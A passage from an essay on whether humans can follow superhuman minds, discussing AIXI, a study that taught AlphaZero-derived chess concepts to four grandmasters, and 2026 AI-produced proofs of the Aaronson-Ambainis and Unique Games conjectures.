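We might still know some general truths about minds we couldn't follow. Hutter suggests that competition could produce a society of agents close to his ideal agent, AIXI. AIXI has an exact definition, so researchers can already try to prove, for example, whether it would trust a teacher. Such a proof wouldn't let anyone follow AIXI's reasoning in a particular case.

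### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Researchers have tried teaching people concepts from a machine that outperforms them. The chess program AlphaZero became far better than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its neural network and taught them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

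They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that the program chose with lines it considered and rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity in the network that separated them. They then filtered these candidate concepts in two ways:

- *Can another program learn it?* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program less than 20% of the time. They trained it on examples of the concept and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
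- *Is it new to people?* They compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from human games, and kept a concept only if the network's activity in AlphaZero's games represented it better. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both filters. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

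| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 after the teaching. Their comments suggest they understood some of the ideas and weren't just copying moves. One grandmaster explained why a bishop move that provoked a pawn advance was better than the natural move. Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a grandmaster apparently didn't learn, playing for space while behind in material. The player found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the teaching but missed it in another afterwards.

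The study is small. The fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and there was no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier for some players. More importantly, the grandmasters were shown only concepts that another program had been able to learn. The results show that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not whether they could learn the ones that were filtered out. The method could also miss any concept that the network doesn't store as a simple direction in its activity.

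### Proofs that machines found

Recent mathematics is a harder test than a chess plan because the ideas are more complicated. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials that take a string of bits and always give a value between 0 and 1. The *influence* of a bit is the average squared change in the value when you flip that bit. The conjecture is that if the polynomial has low degree and its value varies noticeably between inputs, some bit must have a noticeable influence, however many bits there are. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this rules out a large class of quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about random bits.

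*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), published on November 6, presents a proof that AI models produced. The models completed the first version on the third day of a run. It showed that some input bit of a polynomial has an influence of at least a constant times V^8/d^12, where V is the variance of the polynomial's value and d is its degree. The models later improved this bound to V^(5/2)/d^6. Earlier bounds for the general case shrank exponentially as the degree grew.

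Four specialists at MIT and Stanford, who had recently worked on a related problem, received the proof in advance. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), explains it in four main steps and connects each step to earlier mathematics. The paper simplifies the argument by accepting a weaker bound. When the degree doubles, the guaranteed influence falls by a factor of 4,096, compared with 64 in the improved version.

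Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) used the proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, dated four days after the original paper. They needed only a special case of one inequality from the original, which they proved again from scratch. They had spent four months on the problem with help from ChatGPT and had found similar ideas, but not that inequality.

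So people could follow a proof that they had failed to find for 17 years, which is a reason not to take a long-unsolved problem as evidence of cognitive closure. But the proof was fairly close to human mathematics. Turturean describes it as elementary, with steps inspired by earlier work, and the models had begun by collecting known results. Blanc and colleagues also used AI models while working on their explanation, so people did not understand the machine's proof entirely unaided.

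Not everyone who accepts the proof understands it. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson didn't fully understand the proof but considered it correct. A program had checked it in Lean, a formal language for proofs.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

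Part of the problem was bad writing. Moshkovitz complained of irrelevant citations and unclear claims, and an AI model could produce a clearer statement by combining claims from different parts of the paper. We also can't tell from a reaction on the first evening what experts will understand after a year. But with hundreds of proofs arriving together, people could fall permanently behind even if they could understand any one of them.

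### From slightly smarter to far smarter

These successes are only weak evidence that people could follow a mind far above them, because we would expect people to be able to learn from a slightly smarter machine whether or not human understanding has a limit. Suppose you think it equally likely that there is no limit and that there is one far above today's AI. If experts had a 95% chance of understanding this proof with no limit and a 90% chance with one, their success should raise your confidence that there is no limit from 50% to about 51%.

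AI teachers might bridge a larger gap. A superintelligence could explain an idea to a slightly weaker system, which could explain it to a weaker one, and so on down to us. But each explanation might lose part of the idea. If every step preserved 95% of it, only 36% would be left after 20 steps, unless the weaker systems could ask questions.

A more informative test would measure how the effort needed to understand AI's results changes as AI improves. Suppose experts need a week to understand an important proof from today's best system, and this time doubles with each new generation. After 12 generations they would need about 79 years, which is longer than a career. If they still needed only about a week, with the same amount of AI help and for results of similar importance, that would be much better evidence for Deutsch's view than understanding any single proof.
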